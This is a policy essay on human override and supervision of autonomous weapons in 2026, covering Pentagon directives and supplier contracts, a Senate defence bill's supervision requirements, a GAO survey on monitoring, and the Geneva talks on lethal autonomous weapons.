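In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo calling for an "AI-first" fighting force, according to NOTUS. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also moved to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

The "any lawful use" standard does little to secure an override. The directive is internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and the laws of war do not mention overrides, though some lawyers think the duty of precautions implies one. A supplier that accepts this standard therefore leaves decisions about supervision to the government.

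In February and March, Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

Just Security uses the dispute to show how much depends on definitions. If "fully autonomous" covers only weapons that nobody can override, a supplier's ban on fully autonomous use would permit a gun that gives its operator half a second to veto a shot. The same ban would forbid that gun under Human Rights Watch's definition. Under the narrower definition, a nominal override could be worth including to comply with the contract, even if no operator ever managed to use it.

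CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 rules on override are probably still in force.

Politicians and former officials disagree about how much the rewrite matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worries that the Pentagon will hurry it, and that removing people from decisions to kill will make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months, and that the United States has to respond to what its adversaries develop. Horowitz is less concerned about the directive because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.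 That interest in reliability offers some reassurance about malfunctions, but it gives the military little reason to preserve human judgement for its own sake, because a reliable weapon may need no supervisor to hit its intended targets. Horowitz also wants Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. The Army has also ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. These plans mean that the rewritten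 directive could apply to far more weapons than the old one did. The Army would not necessarily give up human approval, because an autonomous vehicle need not choose its own targets.

Governments also need people to apply their rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

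Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The principles come from a memo and are not binding in the way a directive is. Still, an armed force that does not monitor its systems in use cannot find out how often operators stop a mistaken attack or intervene too late.

### What the Senate committee would require

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would demand more than the directive does. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and then lists what autonomous weapons and military AI must have:

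- supervision by human operators
- a method for intervention or termination
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets

The directive only defines supervised weapons and exempts some of them, whereas this list would make supervision and a means of intervention general requirements. It would also give them the force of law, so a defence secretary could not remove them by rewriting a policy. NOTUS points out that the bill still does not explain what human judgement would look like. A half-second veto might count as a means of intervention. The requirement for adequate monitoring data may help the operator most, because a court or inspector could ask whether a red symbol on a map was adequate for the decision she had to make.

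A drone that a human can supervise at takeoff may lose its link to jamming ten minutes later. It could then keep choosing targets if the law required only that its design allow for supervision, but it would have to hold fire if the law required supervision throughout the attack. The wording that the Arms Control Association summarises does not settle which requirement the senators intend, and commanders would have good reason to prefer the looser one.

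The most useful provision may be a repository of incidents, including near misses. It could begin to fill the gap that accident inquiries leave, but only if crews reported the attacks they stopped as well as those they regretted. The records of the weapon's logic would help investigators reconstruct these cases.

The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and would keep the existing system of senior review. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and NOTUS reports that it would stop the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. The final version of the bill was still pending in October,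 so these provisions were not yet law.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since the mid-2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, American and Russian negotiators weakened a draft of possible international rules, according to *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the Ukrainian agency UNN's summary of a Washington Post report. The two delegations secured the removal of a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike, a demand that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", and a provision on ethics.

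The deleted requirement amounted to human approval, because no strike could go ahead without verification. Its removal matters for weapons like the mountain gun, which would have needed a person to check each man before it fired. The requirement might also have covered some missile defences, depending on what counts as AI. Its value would have depended on how thorough the checks were, because a reviewer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male might have satisfied it.

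Dropping the word "predictably" could weaken an override nearly as much. A supervisor notices that something has gone wrong partly because the weapon behaves unexpectedly. Without firm expectations, she has to judge every attack from scratch, and few veto windows are long enough for that.

UNN gives no reasons for either delegation's position. The American position is consistent with Washington's 2016 argument that the right level of human judgement depends on the circumstances. A fixed verification rule would also conflict with the exemption for automatic defence, and a crew facing a dozen missiles could not verify each one. But negotiators could have met this objection by exempting defence against uncrewed objects, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, so it doesn't justify dropping the requirement for attacks on people.

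Russia's reasons are harder to infer, but it has a practical interest in the matter. Just Security describes the V2U, a munition that circles in the air before it strikes, which Russia deployed in February 2025 according to Ukrainian intelligence. It can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. If that is accurate, a duty to verify targets would have prohibited it from operating this way. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its account needs independent confirmation.

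The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a compromise, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal nature. The group could recommend a binding protocol, but the conference did not agree to negotiate one. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

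Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the way to a binding treaty was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee in October. Supporters of a treaty fear that without one, machines will attack faster than people can intervene, more civilians will die by mistake, and nobody will be clearly responsible.

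The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target human beings, and to restrict the rest. On its face, this would ban the mountain gun even if its operator had ten minutes, a good camera and only one man to watch. Heyns would have accepted such a gun if the override gave the operator real power to stop it. The stricter rule is easier to apply because nobody needs to measure how attentive an operator is or how long she has. But it would also ban an accurate, well-supervised gun that might save civilian lives.

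A ban on targeting people directly would still allow weapons that attack tanks, ships and aircraft with people inside. The restrictions that the Red Cross wants for the remaining weapons would determine whether operators need a usable veto. The convention's member states decide by consensus, so the two governments that had human verification struck from the draft in September will have to accept those restrictions.
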